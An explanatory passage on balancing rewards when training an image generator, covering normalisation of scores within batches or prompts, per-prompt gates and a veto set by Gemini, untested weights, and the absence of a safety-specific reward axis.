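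Normalising over the batch also affects the balance, because only the spread among images for the same prompt influences training. If four-fifths of the variance in faithfulness lies between prompts, the normalised scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.45. Faithfulness then has less than half the influence it would have if all the variance lay within prompts, even though its weight is still 1. Normalising within each prompt, as GDPO does, avoids this but inflates trivial differences when all the images for a prompt score nearly the same.

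The gate is also a weight, which Gemini sets to 0 or 1 for each prompt. Unlike a fixed weight, it can make clutter count in a logo but not in a landscape. The veto also does something a fixed weight can't, because it cancels a high preference score without adding a reward for clean images. The team compared these rules with alternatives but never varied the equal weights, so the rules have better experimental support. Repeating the training with a weight of 0.5 or 2 on each axis in turn would show whether the balance matters much once the gates are in place. Liu and colleagues' experiment with answer length suggests that it might not, at least for rewards that are easy to earn.

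No choice of weights can make up for a missing axis. None of the three axes is specifically about safety, so harmful content can lower the reward only if Arena's voters penalized it or the prompt's checklist mentions it.
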